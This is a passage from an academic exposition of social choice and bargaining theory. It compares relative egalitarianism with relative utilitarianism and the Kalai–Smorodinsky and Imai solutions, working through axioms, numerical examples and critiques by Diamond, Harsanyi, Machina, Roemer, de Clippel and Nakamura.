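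The reply defends relative egalitarianism less well than it defends leximin in general. Sakamoto assumes that we can already compare how well off different people are, and so do Fleurbaey and colleagues. Normalized utilities may not allow this, as the kindergarten example showed. If the only acceptable options are to rescue Jones now or to wait, the rule likewise ranks waiting higher, because waiting leaves only Jones at 0, while rescuing Jones now leaves millions of viewers at 0.

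Scanlon's judgement also does not directly support the lottery that the rule selects for Ben and the 99 others. In moving from b to the lottery, Ben gains 0.14 and each of the others loses 0.16, so their losses are not trivial compared with his gain. To justify the lottery, an egalitarian has to either rely on the longer argument from replication or hold that Ben's gain comes first simply because he has the least under b.

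## Relative utilitarianism: adding the same normalized utilities

Relative utilitarianism uses the same 0–1 scale as relative egalitarianism, but it ranks lotteries by the sum of people's normalized utilities. The ranking therefore depends on the sizes of gains and losses and on how many people have them.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the sums are 2 for a, 1.9 for b and 1 for c. Since a lottery's sum is an average of its outcomes' sums, the rule selects a with certainty, which leaves Ben at 0. The relative egalitarian lottery of b and c has a sum of 22/13, or about 1.69.

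The sum for a is only 0.1 higher than the sum for b. Moving from a to b gains Ben 0.4, but Ana loses 0.2 and Cleo loses 0.3. If b were worth more than 0.5 to Ben, it would have the highest sum. With 99 people like Cleo and one like Ben, the sums are 99 for a and 69.7 for b, so a wins whatever b is worth to Ben.

If there are only two options and nobody is indifferent, each person gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so each option's sum is its number of votes. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, suggests that her characterization of the rule can be seen as generalizing Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on majority rule to more than two options.

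Relative utilitarianism satisfies four of Sprumont's five axioms. The Pareto Principle and Anonymity hold for a sum with equal weights. Separability holds because a person who is indifferent between two options adds the same amount to both sums. An inessential expansion changes nobody's normalized utilities, so the sums stay the same.

The rule violates only Preference for Compromise, because a poor compromise can have a lower sum than both extremes. For example, a compromise between a and c worth 0.3 to each of Ana, Ben and Cleo would have a sum of only 0.9. Option b, also a compromise between a and c, causes no violation because its sum is higher than that of c, which is all the axiom requires.

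### The axioms of Dhillon and Mertens

Dhillon and Mertens require society's preferences, like those of its members, to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If the Pareto principle also holds, then by Harsanyi's theorem a weighted sum of individual utilities represents society's preferences for each profile. The remaining step is to show that the weights are equal when the utilities are normalized.

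So far the weights can depend on the whole profile in any way. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give two examples. A paternalistic planner could decide that people who prefer a to b have bad taste and give them almost no weight. A planner who wanted to protect minorities could give extra weight to people whose preferences are unlike everybody else's. Both planners could satisfy Harsanyi's conditions in every profile.

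Dhillon and Mertens use four further conditions to exclude such rules.

- Anonymity prevents the weights from depending on people's names. It does not make them equal, because people with different preferences can still have different weights.
- Independence of Redundant Alternatives, which Sprumont later adapted, prevents society from responding to how people rate options that are equivalent to lotteries over the others. Combined with Pareto indifference, it lets the weights depend only on which lists of utilities the available lotteries can produce. The paternalist's rule fails because it depends on which option is called a.
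- A weak monotonicity condition, much like the weaker version of Separability in the previous section, keeps society's ranking of two lotteries the same when Dora acquires preferences but remains indifferent between those two. When there are enough such pairs of lotteries, her new preferences cannot change the relative weights of the other people.
- Continuity requires that small changes in people's preferences not make the social ranking jump, apart from one exception described below.

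Continuity excludes rules that the other conditions allow. As Börgers and Choo point out, without it a person's weight could depend on how many others have exactly the same preferences. For example, a rule could give two people with identical preferences half a weight each, so that together they count as one person. If Cleo's preferences matched Ana's, the two of them together would have no more influence than Ben. The slightest change in Cleo's preferences would restore full weight to both.

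The exception is necessary because relative utilitarianism can be discontinuous. Suppose Ann's normalized utilities from three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, while Ben's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The sums are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1, so the middle option is best for any positive ε, however small. At ε = 0 the sums are equal, and society is indifferent between the three options. Graciela Chichilnisky had shown that no anonymous rule that respects unanimity can be continuous everywhere. Dhillon and Mertens therefore allow a discontinuity where society becomes indifferent between all options.

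Dhillon concedes that this continuity axiom has no clear ethical interpretation. It can show that a rule is unsatisfactory, but not why fairness favours the right one. The other conditions are easier to defend. Dhillon and Mertens say the main change from Arrow's system is to drop the requirement that society ignore how strong people's preferences are.

Their theorem leaves out societies in which everyone's preferences are either identical or exactly opposed, as Peitler and Schlag note, although Dhillon says a simpler argument covers them. It also keeps the set of options fixed. Sprumont observes that none of its axioms links rankings across different acceptable sets, even though enlarging the set typically changes how relative utilitarianism ranks the original options. Dhillon and Mertens intend the set to contain everyone's best and worst alternatives from some universal set, so they have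 less need to say what happens when it grows.

### Other routes to equal weights

Dhillon's own approach avoids assuming continuity by strengthening the Pareto principle. Her Extended Pareto axiom applies when society is divided into two groups, each with a collective preference that depends only on its members' preferences. It requires society to prefer one lottery to another if both groups do. It follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. Börgers and Choo found errors in both the main theorem and its proof in the version published in 1998, and they do not know whether the result can be repaired.

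Their own axiomatization uses simpler versions of her conditions. They look at how a planner trades off two people's chances of getting their best outcome instead of their worst, when everybody else is indifferent. If this rate of exchange is always one to one, the planner is a relative utilitarian. They derive it in three steps:

1. Separability: the rate for two people does not depend on anyone else's preferences. Each person's weight can then depend only on that person's own preferences, which rules out extra weight for unusual preferences.
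2. Invariance: the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. With enough options, a series of such changes can turn any preferences into any others, so each person's weight must be constant. This rules out paternalism.
3. Anonymity: the constant weights are equal.

The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. It covers only a specially constructed collection of profiles, though this collection comes arbitrarily close to every profile in which nobody is indifferent among all the options. Börgers and Choo leave open whether a natural set of axioms works for all profiles. They present their conditions as describing a planner's choices and do not claim that a planner ought to satisfy them.

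In a 1998 article, Edi Karni assumes that a given chance of one's best outcome, with one's worst outcome otherwise, is equally good for everyone, and allows different people to face different lotteries. Suppose one allocation gives Ann the equivalent of a 0.8 chance and Ben the equivalent of a 0.3 chance, while another swaps their positions and changes nothing for anyone else. Karni requires society to be indifferent between the two.

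Uzi Segal's *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000) is about dividing a bundle of goods. It holds people's preferences fixed and varies the bundle. Its central judgement is that if one person gets everything, it should not matter to society who that is. When each person's utility is scaled so that receiving nothing is 0 and receiving the whole bundle is 1, the utilities sum to 1 whoever gets everything.

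An egalitarian can accept both Karni's judgement and Segal's, because leximin is also indifferent between (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), and between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The judgements support the sum over leximin only if we also require society to maximize expected utility.

Leximin violates the impartiality axiom in Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024). The axiom requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a person's preference by the difference in that person's normalized utility between the two lotteries.

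We can apply this to Ana, Ben and Cleo by bringing back the first option d, which gave Ben and Cleo the same utilities as b but gave Ana 0.9. Let lottery x select a with probability 1/11 and b with probability 10/11. Let lottery y select c with probability 1/11 and d with probability 10/11.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9/11 | 9/11 |
| Ben | 4/11 | 5/11 |
| Cleo | 8/11 | 7/11 |

Ana is indifferent between x and y, Ben gains 1/11 by moving from x to y, and Cleo loses 1/11. Impartiality therefore requires society to be indifferent. In a weighted sum, Ben's gain and Cleo's loss cancel only if their weights are equal. Karni and Weymark prove that a suitable pair of lotteries exists for any two people, provided that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent and that person is not. With three people, this condition requires at least four options,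 so a, b and c alone are not enough.

This argument uses only one profile, whereas Anonymity compares two. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont wrote in 1998 that deriving equal weights appears impossible without some such comparison. Karni and Weymark show that it is possible if one has information about the strength of preferences as well as the rankings.

Relative egalitarianism ranks y above x because the lowest utility is 5/11 under y and 4/11 under x. An egalitarian will say that Ben's gain and Cleo's loss do not cancel out, since Ben already has less. The impartiality axiom thus assumes much of what utilitarians and egalitarians dispute. Measuring gains and losses on the 0–1 scale is also a normative choice. Karni and Weymark say that the scale treats people as though they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they do not. They call their arguments for this measure contentious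 and do not claim that their theorem is a compelling reason to adopt relative utilitarianism.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, give another characterization of relative utilitarianism, for any number of people and options. They mainly advocate a variant that measures each person's range only over efficient lotteries, under which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Options that are worse for everyone than some alternative then cannot widen anyone's range. Their measure of inefficiency is the difference between the highest possible sum of normalized utilities and a lottery's sum, divided by the number of people. In the original example with a, b and c, each person's range over the efficient lotteries is still 0 to 1. The inefficiency is 0 for a, 0.03 for b and 0.10 for the relative egalitarian lottery, so raising Ben from 0 to 7/13 lowers average utility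 by about a tenth of the full range.

### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, published as a comment in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1967, uses a coin toss between two people with opposite preferences. If Ann wants a and Ben wants b, a lottery that selects a with probability p and b otherwise gives Ann a normalized utility of p and Ben 1 − p. The sum is always 1, so relative utilitarianism ranks all these lotteries equally. Relative egalitarianism ranks a lottery higher the closer p is to 1/2.

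Diamond objected to requiring society to maximize expected utility, though not to Ann and Ben doing so in their own choices. The requirement includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, must not change how they rank. If society is indifferent between a and b, it must therefore remain indifferent when we mix each of them equally with b. The first mixture is the coin toss, and the second is just b. Anyone who thinks the toss is better than b, because it gives Ann a chance, has to reject the axiom for society.

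Defenders of expected utility sometimes reply that the example leaves out relevant details of the outcomes. If it matters how Ben came to win, then "Ben wins after a fair toss" and "Ben wins because society picked him" are different outcomes, and society can value the first more highly without violating independence. But relative utilitarianism as defined here still ranks the two equally unless Ann and Ben themselves care about how the decision is made. If they care only about who wins, each has the same utility in both outcomes, so the sum is also the same.

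The example supports equal chances, which are not the same as equal results. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues extended the example with a policy under which either both Ann and Ben get what they want or neither does, depending on the coin toss.

| | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | Expected utility (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always wins | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The coin picks a winner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
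| Shared fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Many people would put shared fate first, since neither person ends up worse off than the other. Relative utilitarianism ranks all three policies equally because the two people's expected utilities add up to 1 under each. Relative egalitarianism puts the first policy last, as Diamond would, but it ranks the other two equally, since it compares only people's prospects before the draw.

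### The price: society's ranking fails the independence axiom

Relative egalitarianism also violates independence when no options tie. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it ranks b above a because the lowest utility is 0.4 under b and 0 under a. If we mix each option equally with c, the order reverses. The mixture of b and c gives Cleo only 0.35, while the mixture of a and c gives everyone 0.5. Option c already gives Ben his maximum utility of 1, so the other half of the mixture is more useful if it helps Ana and Cleo.

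This can lead society to abandon its own plans. Suppose a coin toss will either impose c or leave society free to choose between a and b. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose a if the choice arises, since everyone then has an expected utility of 0.5. But if the choice does arise, b ranks above a, so society switches to b, even though nobody's preferences have changed and society has learned nothing about the options that its plan hadn't allowed for. A relative utilitarian would plan to choose a and then do so.

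Diamond's case is worse, because the rule might never reach a decision. Society prefers the fair toss to a, so it tosses the coin. If the coin lands in favour of a and society applies the rule again, it compares a, which leaves Ben at 0, with another toss, which gives both people 0.5. The rule favours tossing again, and the same happens if the coin lands in favour of b.

Repeated tossing makes everyone worse off in expectation if it delays the decision. Suppose each extra toss reduces whatever utility people eventually get by 1 percent. After any result, another toss still raises the lowest expected utility from 0 to nearly half of what is left, so relative egalitarianism favors tossing again. If society stopped after a hundred extra tosses, it would have lost about 63 percent of the benefit, and each person's expected utility, viewed from the start, would be about 0.18 instead of 0.5. Under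 relative utilitarianism, society stops after the first toss, because another would only reduce the sum of utilities.

### Harsanyi's defence and Machina's reply

Harsanyi answered his critics in a 1975 article, *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions*, where he argued that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality. If expected utility is the right standard for a person's private choices, he thought, someone who decides for others should meet a standard at least as high. Peitler and Schlag similarly require society to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, reasoning that individuals are rational in this sense and aggregation should preserve that rationality.

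Harsanyi also doubted that tossing a coin makes a decision fairer. Even if it did, he argued, another lottery would be unnecessary, because birth can be seen as a lottery that already gave everyone an equal chance of being each person, including Ben an equal chance of being Ann.

The first argument is strong against a society that keeps tossing coins or makes everyone worse off by dropping its plans. It is weaker against Diamond's original judgement, because a society has to justify its decision to both Ann and Ben, while a person choosing between her own possible futures has nobody else to be fair to. Under the second argument, Ben has to accept a chance that he had only in a thought experiment. If society picks Ann without a toss, the actual Ben still has no chance of getting b.

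The economist Mark Machina dealt with the problem of repeated tosses in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). In his example, a mother has one treat to give to either her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Benjamin loses the toss, reminds her that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and demands another. Machina expects any sensible mother to refuse because Benjamin has had his chance.

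The mother's refusal to toss again is consistent because giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is not the same as giving it to her without one. The argument that she must toss again assumes that a risk becomes irrelevant once it has been resolved. Machina rejects this assumption for people whose preferences violate independence. Benjamin bore a real risk of losing in return for a chance of winning, and anyone who ignores this after the toss is applying a principle that the mother never accepted.

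For Ann and Ben, this means ranking complete plans before the first toss. The plan to toss once gives each a utility of 0.5. The plan to toss again only if the coin favours a selects a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. It gives Ann 0.25 and Ben 0.75, so it ranks below a single toss. The plan to toss again after either result still gives both 0.5, but any utility lost through the extra toss makes it worse. In the example with c, society would likewise stick to its plan to choose a.

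Machina's reply removes the inconsistency, but it requires a record of earlier draws, and the only inputs to Sprumont's rule are the acceptable set and people's preferences over it. Society has to either add that record or make the first draw binding. It could make the draw binding by law. If only lawful options are acceptable, a law against departing from the draw leaves a single acceptable option and therefore nothing to rank.

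Letting past risks count also raises Harsanyi's point about birth again. If Ben's lost toss weakens his claim to another, a critic can ask why losing an earlier lottery, in a different decision or through bad luck in life, does not also weaken it. The most natural answer is that only a draw society held to settle this dispute can settle it. But then society must decide where one dispute ends and the next begins. If Ann and Ben face the same choice every year, a fair toss gives them equal chances each year, while taking turns gives them equal results over any even number of years.

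## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: the same idea in bargaining

The idea of giving people equal normalized utilities comes from bargaining theory. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) proposed it for two parties in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, and Sprumont notes that their article is generally credited with the first modern formulation of relative egalitarianism. *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* uses the term "relative egalitarianism" for the principle their solution expresses.

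In John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, two parties can reach any of a set of utility pairs by agreement, including agreements to use a lottery. If the talks fail, they get a pair of utilities called the disagreement point. A bargaining solution selects one pair from the set.

To find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, we first ask how well each party could do among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. These two maximum utilities form the ideal point, which is usually out of reach because no single agreement gives both parties their best outcome. We then draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and choose the highest feasible point on it. If dᵢ is party i's disagreement utility and mᵢ is their maximum, the chosen pair satisfies

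(U₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (U₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

and no other feasible pair gives both parties a larger share of their greatest possible gain.

Suppose that disagreement gives both parties 0 and that they can divide one unit of utility in any way. The ideal point is (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (0.5, 0.5). If the second party can no longer get more than 0.5, the ideal point moves to (1, 0.5) and the solution to (2/3, 1/3). Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over disagreement, stays at (0.5, 0.5). Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, uses these two problems to illustrate a criticism Luce and Raiffa made of Nash. What parties can hope for affects how they negotiate, so a party whose best prospect has shrunk will plausibly settle for less.

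### Restricted monotonicity

Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution share three axioms: both are efficient, treat the parties symmetrically, and do not depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale. Nash also required that if the agreement selected from a set is still available in a subset, it is selected there too. Later writers called this independence of irrelevant alternatives, although it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates Nash's condition in the example above, because (0.5, 0.5) remains available after the second party's prospects shrink but is no longer selected.

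Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition with a monotonicity axiom, which Sprumont calls Restricted Monotonicity. It requires that if new agreements become available and nobody's minimum or maximum utility changes, nobody ends up with less than before.

Nash's solution fails this test. Suppose disagreement gives both parties 0, and they can agree on any lottery over (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Both solutions select (0.75, 0.75). If an agreement worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, Nash's solution moves to it because 1 × 0.7 is larger than 0.75 × 0.75. The second party loses 0.05, although all the earlier agreements are still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a mixture of (1, 0.7) and (0, 1) that gives both parties 10/13, or about 0.77.

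For two parties, only one solution satisfies all four axioms. To see why, we can put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the ideal point at (1, 1). We also assume that parties may discard utility, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible. Let (k, k) be the highest feasible point with equal utilities.

1. Consider a smaller problem that allows only (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k), disagreement, and mixtures of these. It is symmetric, so both parties must get the same utility, and efficiency makes that utility k.
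2. The original problem adds agreements without changing anyone's minimum or maximum. By Restricted Monotonicity, both parties must still get at least k.
3. No agreement gives one party more than k and the other at least k. If one gave the first party more than k, we could mix in a small chance of the second party's best outcome and raise both above k, which contradicts the choice of k. The solution is therefore (k, k).

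Restricted Monotonicity resembles Independence of Inessential Expansions, since both apply only when everyone's range stays the same. But it also requires solidarity, meaning that nobody may lose when the possibilities grow. Sprumont attributes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's egalitarian character to this requirement, while his own theorem relies on Preference for Compromise instead. Relative utilitarianism satisfies Independence of Inessential Expansions but violates Restricted Monotonicity, because in the example it moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7) and the second party loses.

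### Rankings and starting points

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects one agreement and does not rank the others. A ranking that put this agreement first and ordered the rest by the sum of their utilities would fit the solution as well as leximin does. Sprumont's rule ranks every lottery over the acceptable options, so it can compare two proposals even when neither is the best available.

Even the option he ranks first can differ from the bargaining solution, because bargaining theory measures each party's gain from the disagreement outcome, while relative egalitarianism measures it from the person's worst acceptable outcome.

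Suppose Ann and Ben can choose between options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they disagree, the status quo continues, which is worth (0.5, 0). Ann could gain at most 0.5, by getting her favourite option. Ben could also gain at most 0.5, because any agreement that gave him more would leave Ann below the status quo. The ideal point is therefore (1, 0.5). The line from the status quo to the ideal point leaves the feasible set at (0.75, 0.25), where each party gets half of their greatest possible gain. They can reach this point with a lottery that selects Ann's option with probability 0.75.

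Relative egalitarianism treats the status quo as one more acceptable option. It lies within both people's ranges, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A fair coin toss, worth (0.5, 0.5), comes first. Ben gets the whole benefit of the agreement, because Ann gets no more than she already had.

In a real negotiation, Ann would have no reason to accept this. Nash meant his solution to describe the likely outcome between rational bargainers, and Driesen reads the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in a similar way. Sprumont instead treats the bargaining solution as a fair procedure for a benevolent third party when he compares it with his own rule. Such an arbitrator has to ask whether Ann is entitled to her advantage. If she owes it to luck or theft, starting from the status quo would reward her for it.

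Relative egalitarianism can take such an entitlement into account only through the acceptable set. If Ann has a right to at least 0.5, society can exclude the option worth (0, 1) and add a fair toss between the two original options as a new option. Ann's utilities then range from 0.5 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 0.5. The best lottery puts each of them at the midpoint of their own range, which is again (0.75, 0.25).

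Bargaining theorists must also decide whether agreements that somebody would refuse should affect the solution. If we calculated the ideal point from the whole feasible set, it would be (1, 1), and the line from (0.5, 0) would end at (2/3, 1/3). Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, shows that a similar choice matters for the axioms, because individual monotonicity is much stronger when it covers every feasible point, including those worse for somebody than disagreement.

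### Three parties and Imai's solution

With three people, insisting on equal shares can waste utility. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have options a, b and c as before, and disagreement gives each of them 0. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1). The only lottery over the options that gives all three the same utility is a fair coin toss between a and c, which gives each person 0.5.

Bargaining theorists usually assume that people can discard utility, which makes the point (7/13, 7/13, 7/13) feasible. The three can choose b with probability 10/13 and c with probability 3/13, and Ana can discard 1/13 of the 8/13 that this lottery gives her. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person 7/13, even though nobody else benefits from what Ana discards.

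The third step of the proof above shows that this cannot happen with two parties. If one party could rise above the common level, mixing in the other party's best outcome would lift them both above it. With three people, a lottery that raises Ben may lower Cleo, as happens when c, Ben's favourite, gets more probability.

*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) proposes a solution that removes the waste by raising the other people's utilities after the first people get stuck, as in the earlier procedure for finding the best lottery. Ben and Cleo stop at 7/13, and Ana continues to 8/13. Whenever disagreement gives everyone their worst outcome, Imai's solution selects the same utilities that relative egalitarianism ranks first.

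However, Imai's solution violates Restricted Monotonicity. Suppose a new option f is worth 0.56 to each of the three, which changes nobody's best or worst outcome. The average of Ben's and Cleo's utilities is 0.56 under f, 0.55 under b and 0.5 under a and c, so any lottery that gives some probability to a, b or c leaves Ben or Cleo below 0.56. Imai's solution therefore selects f for certain, and Ana falls from 8/13, about 0.62, to 0.56. The plain Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises all three from 7/13 to 0.56, but Ana gains only because, before f was added, it gave her 1/13 less than Imai's solution did.

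Imai uses a weaker condition, that a person must not lose from an expansion if the other people can reach only the same combinations of utilities as before. This does not protect Ana, because f lets Ben and Cleo have 0.56 each, which they could not both have before. Imai proves that only one solution satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a restricted version of Nash's independence axiom. Under the restricted version, removing unselected agreements can change the outcome only if it changes the ideal point. Driesen drops symmetry and characterizes weighted versions of the solution, in which some people's utilities rise faster than others'.

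### What a set of utilities leaves out

A bargaining solution depends only on utilities, so two problems with the same utility set and disagreement point must have the same solution in utilities, whatever the parties are bargaining over. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) gives five examples. In each, disagreement gives both parties zero utility, and the reachable utility pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is always (2, 2).

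| What the parties can divide | Their preferences | An agreement worth (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $4 in total | Both are neutral towards risk | $2 each |
| Up to $16 for the first party or $4 for the second | Both are neutral towards risk | A fair toss: $16 for the first or $4 for the second |
| Up to $4 in total | The first likes risk, the second dislikes it | A fair toss for the $4 |
| Up to $16 for the first party or $4 for the second | The first dislikes risk, the second is neutral | $4 for the first and $2 for the second |
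| Four apples and four bananas | The first values only the number of fruits, the second prefers a mixture | Two apples and two bananas each |

An even split is the obvious answer in the first row, where the parties' positions are identical. In the other rows, only the utilities are symmetric. De Clippel does not think treating all five rows alike must be wrong, but he sees no straightforward argument for it. A solution based on utilities alone also cannot guarantee some simple forms of fairness, such as a fifty-fifty split of a single good, which Chen and Maskin (1999) mention in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*.

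John Roemer made this a general criticism in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). As Sprumont summarizes it, working with utility sets makes the axioms stronger than the arguments for them justify. People usually defend Restricted Monotonicity by imagining that resources increase while preferences stay the same. But the axiom also applies when a utility set expands because somebody's preferences have changed.

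The earlier example of two people sharing $100 illustrates the problem. If utility is proportional to money for both, each gets $50 and a normalized utility of 0.5. If the second person then becomes more risk-averse, so that their utility is proportional to the square root of money, the utility set expands, although both ranges still run from 0 to 1. The solution now gives each person a normalized utility of 0.62. Both utilities have risen, as the axiom requires, but the second person gets $38 instead of $50. Their 0.62 can't be meaningfully compared with their earlier 0.5 because the two numbers represent different preferences.

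Roemer concluded that principles of justice must consider which goods people receive, not only how well those goods satisfy their preferences. In his reply, *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, Scanlon (1986) agrees with this conclusion and with the criticism of bargaining theory. But he disputes a theorem in Roemer's article that appears to show that equality of resources amounts to equality of welfare. One of the theorem's axioms requires society to distribute two collections of goods in the same way whenever they have the same consequences for utility, even if the goods are different. Scanlon thinks no one would accept this axiom unless they already believed that only utility matters.

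He instead proposes justifying a list of resources by interests that people share, such as food, education and the freedom to practise a religion. Once people have a fair share of religious freedom, he argues, justice does not require compensating someone whose faith is especially burdensome. Such believers keep their faith because they think it right, and would not regard its burdens as bad luck. A rule that uses only preferences cannot distinguish these burdens from ones that people do regard as bad luck.

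### Bringing the goods back in

De Clippel responds by defining the problem in terms of goods and preferences. In his model, a bargaining problem consists of the bundles of goods that the two parties can obtain and each party's preferences over lotteries. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, which is the worst outcome for each. The monotonicity axiom now applies only when the set of bundles grows and preferences stay fixed, which is the case its defenders had in mind.

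He adds the condition that preferences over unavailable bundles must not affect the solution. If there are at least two goods, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies this condition along with efficiency, anonymity and some technical axioms.

With only one good, such as money, another solution also satisfies the axioms. It gives each party a normalized utility of 0.5, then divides further gains in proportion to the largest amount of money each could get. Suppose the first party could get at most $3 and the second at most $1, and they can agree on any normalized utilities near the middle that add up to 1.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both 0.6, while the alternative gives them 0.65 and 0.55. The alternative is anonymous because it favours whichever party could get more money, regardless of who that is. With several goods, de Clippel's version of the alternative has to express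 each party's best outcome as a standard bundle that may not be available, so it violates the new condition.

That condition also has a drawback. De Clippel discusses Roemer's example of two risk-neutral people who can agree on any lottery over three outcomes: the first person gets a silver dollar, the second gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. If only preferences over these lotteries count, the only relevant information is that each person wants their own prize to be as likely as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions are then both a fair coin toss between the two prizes. Roemer expected real bargainers to make the silver dollar much more likely. De Clippel remarks that in the first person's place he would let the other have the car, because doing someone such a favour is worth more to him than a dollar.

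To reach Roemer's prediction, we could equalize the monetary value of the two chances. If the car is worth $100,000, the lottery would have to award the silver dollar with a probability of 100,000/100,001, making each person's chance worth just under $1. The fair toss is worth 50 cents to the first person and $50,000 to the second, so replacing it with this lottery gives the first person about 50 cents and takes almost $50,000 from the second. Responding to the value of the goods therefore does not automatically give a more sensible result.

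Sprumont also starts from options and preferences, but he assumes nothing about what the options are. De Clippel's parties divide private goods and care only about their own share. Sprumont's theorem holds for any number of people, while de Clippel's covers two and, in Sprumont's view, seems difficult to generalize. Sprumont does not list the condition about unavailable bundles as a separate axiom because his definition of an aggregation rule already excludes preferences over unacceptable options.

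This answers only half of Roemer's criticism. An inessential expansion adds options and keeps preferences fixed, so Sprumont's independence axiom does not equate a change in preferences with an increase in resources. But his axioms imply that the names of options do not matter and that society may use only normalized utilities. Relative egalitarianism therefore also recommends the fair toss between the silver dollar and the Rolls-Royce. Sprumont derives from his axioms what bargaining theory had assumed, so it is easier to see which axioms one could reject to avoid this result. Someone who agrees with Roemer that the kind of good matters must give up Independence of Inessential Expansions or Pareto indifference, since together they imply neutrality.

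### Nakamura's defence: responsibility for one's own skills

Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, returns to utility sets but gives the scale a moral justification. The paper assumes that utilities are already comparable between people and that the status quo gives everyone a utility of 0. A person's ability is the highest utility they could reach if they could dictate the outcome. The rules divide each person's utility by their ability before comparing people.

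In Nakamura's example, Ann and Bob divide a fixed amount of capital, which each uses to produce consumption goods. Ann is much more productive. If this is because of innate talent or her parents' income, Bob should get extra capital to compensate. But if their talents hardly differ and they had the same opportunities to learn, we can infer that Bob made less effort. Nakamura argues that Bob is then responsible for his lower productivity and should not get extra capital for it.

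Suppose Ann can turn the whole stock of capital into 3 units of consumption and Bob can turn it into 1, and that each person's output is proportional to the capital they get. Without scaling, maximin gives Ann a quarter of the capital and Bob three quarters, so each consumes 0.75. If we first divide Ann's consumption by 3 and Bob's by 1, maximin gives each of them half the capital, so Ann consumes 1.5 and Bob 0.5.

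In ordinary bargaining theory, scale invariance means that a person's share should not depend on the unit of their utility scale, because the unit is arbitrary. In Nakamura's setting the unit is meaningful, and the axiom requires that someone who works hard enough to double their attainable utility should get twice as much utility from the chosen outcome.

The other basic axioms are anonymity, continuity, a mild form of efficiency and a limited version of Nash's independence condition, which applies only when everyone has the same ability before and after options are removed. Nakamura proves that the rules satisfying all five axioms are those that maximize some continuous function of ability-scaled utilities. The function must treat people symmetrically, increase when everyone gains, and double when all scaled utilities double. The sum and the minimum both qualify. Adding Hammond Equity,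 restricted to people of equal ability, leaves only the rule that maximizes the minimum scaled utility.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not among these rules because it can fail the efficiency condition, which requires that in at least one selected outcome, nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose two people can reach only the utilities (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and anything obtained from these by discarding utility, and cannot use lotteries. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (0.5, 0.5), although either person's utility could rise to 1 without lowering the other's. Maximin permits (0.5, 0.5) too, but it also permits (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Nakamura characterizes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by accepting a weaker efficiency condition and requiring equal utilities whenever the problem is symmetric.

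Nakamura also states that maximin on this scale and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution coincide whenever the utility set is convex, as it is when lotteries are available. This is true for two people but not for three. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana's utility can be anything from 7/13 to 8/13 under maximin, but must be 7/13 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The argument from responsibility gives relative egalitarianism some support, but only in the narrow class of cases to which Nakamura limits it, where talents barely differ and everyone has had equal opportunities. In Sprumont's setting, a person's best acceptable outcome may depend on what the law allows or what other people can supply, and has no general connection with effort. If illness limits how much someone can benefit from any option, dividing by their maximum holds them responsible for being ill. Nakamura also assumes that utilities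 are comparable, so the 0–1 scale is no longer needed for its original purpose of making them comparable.

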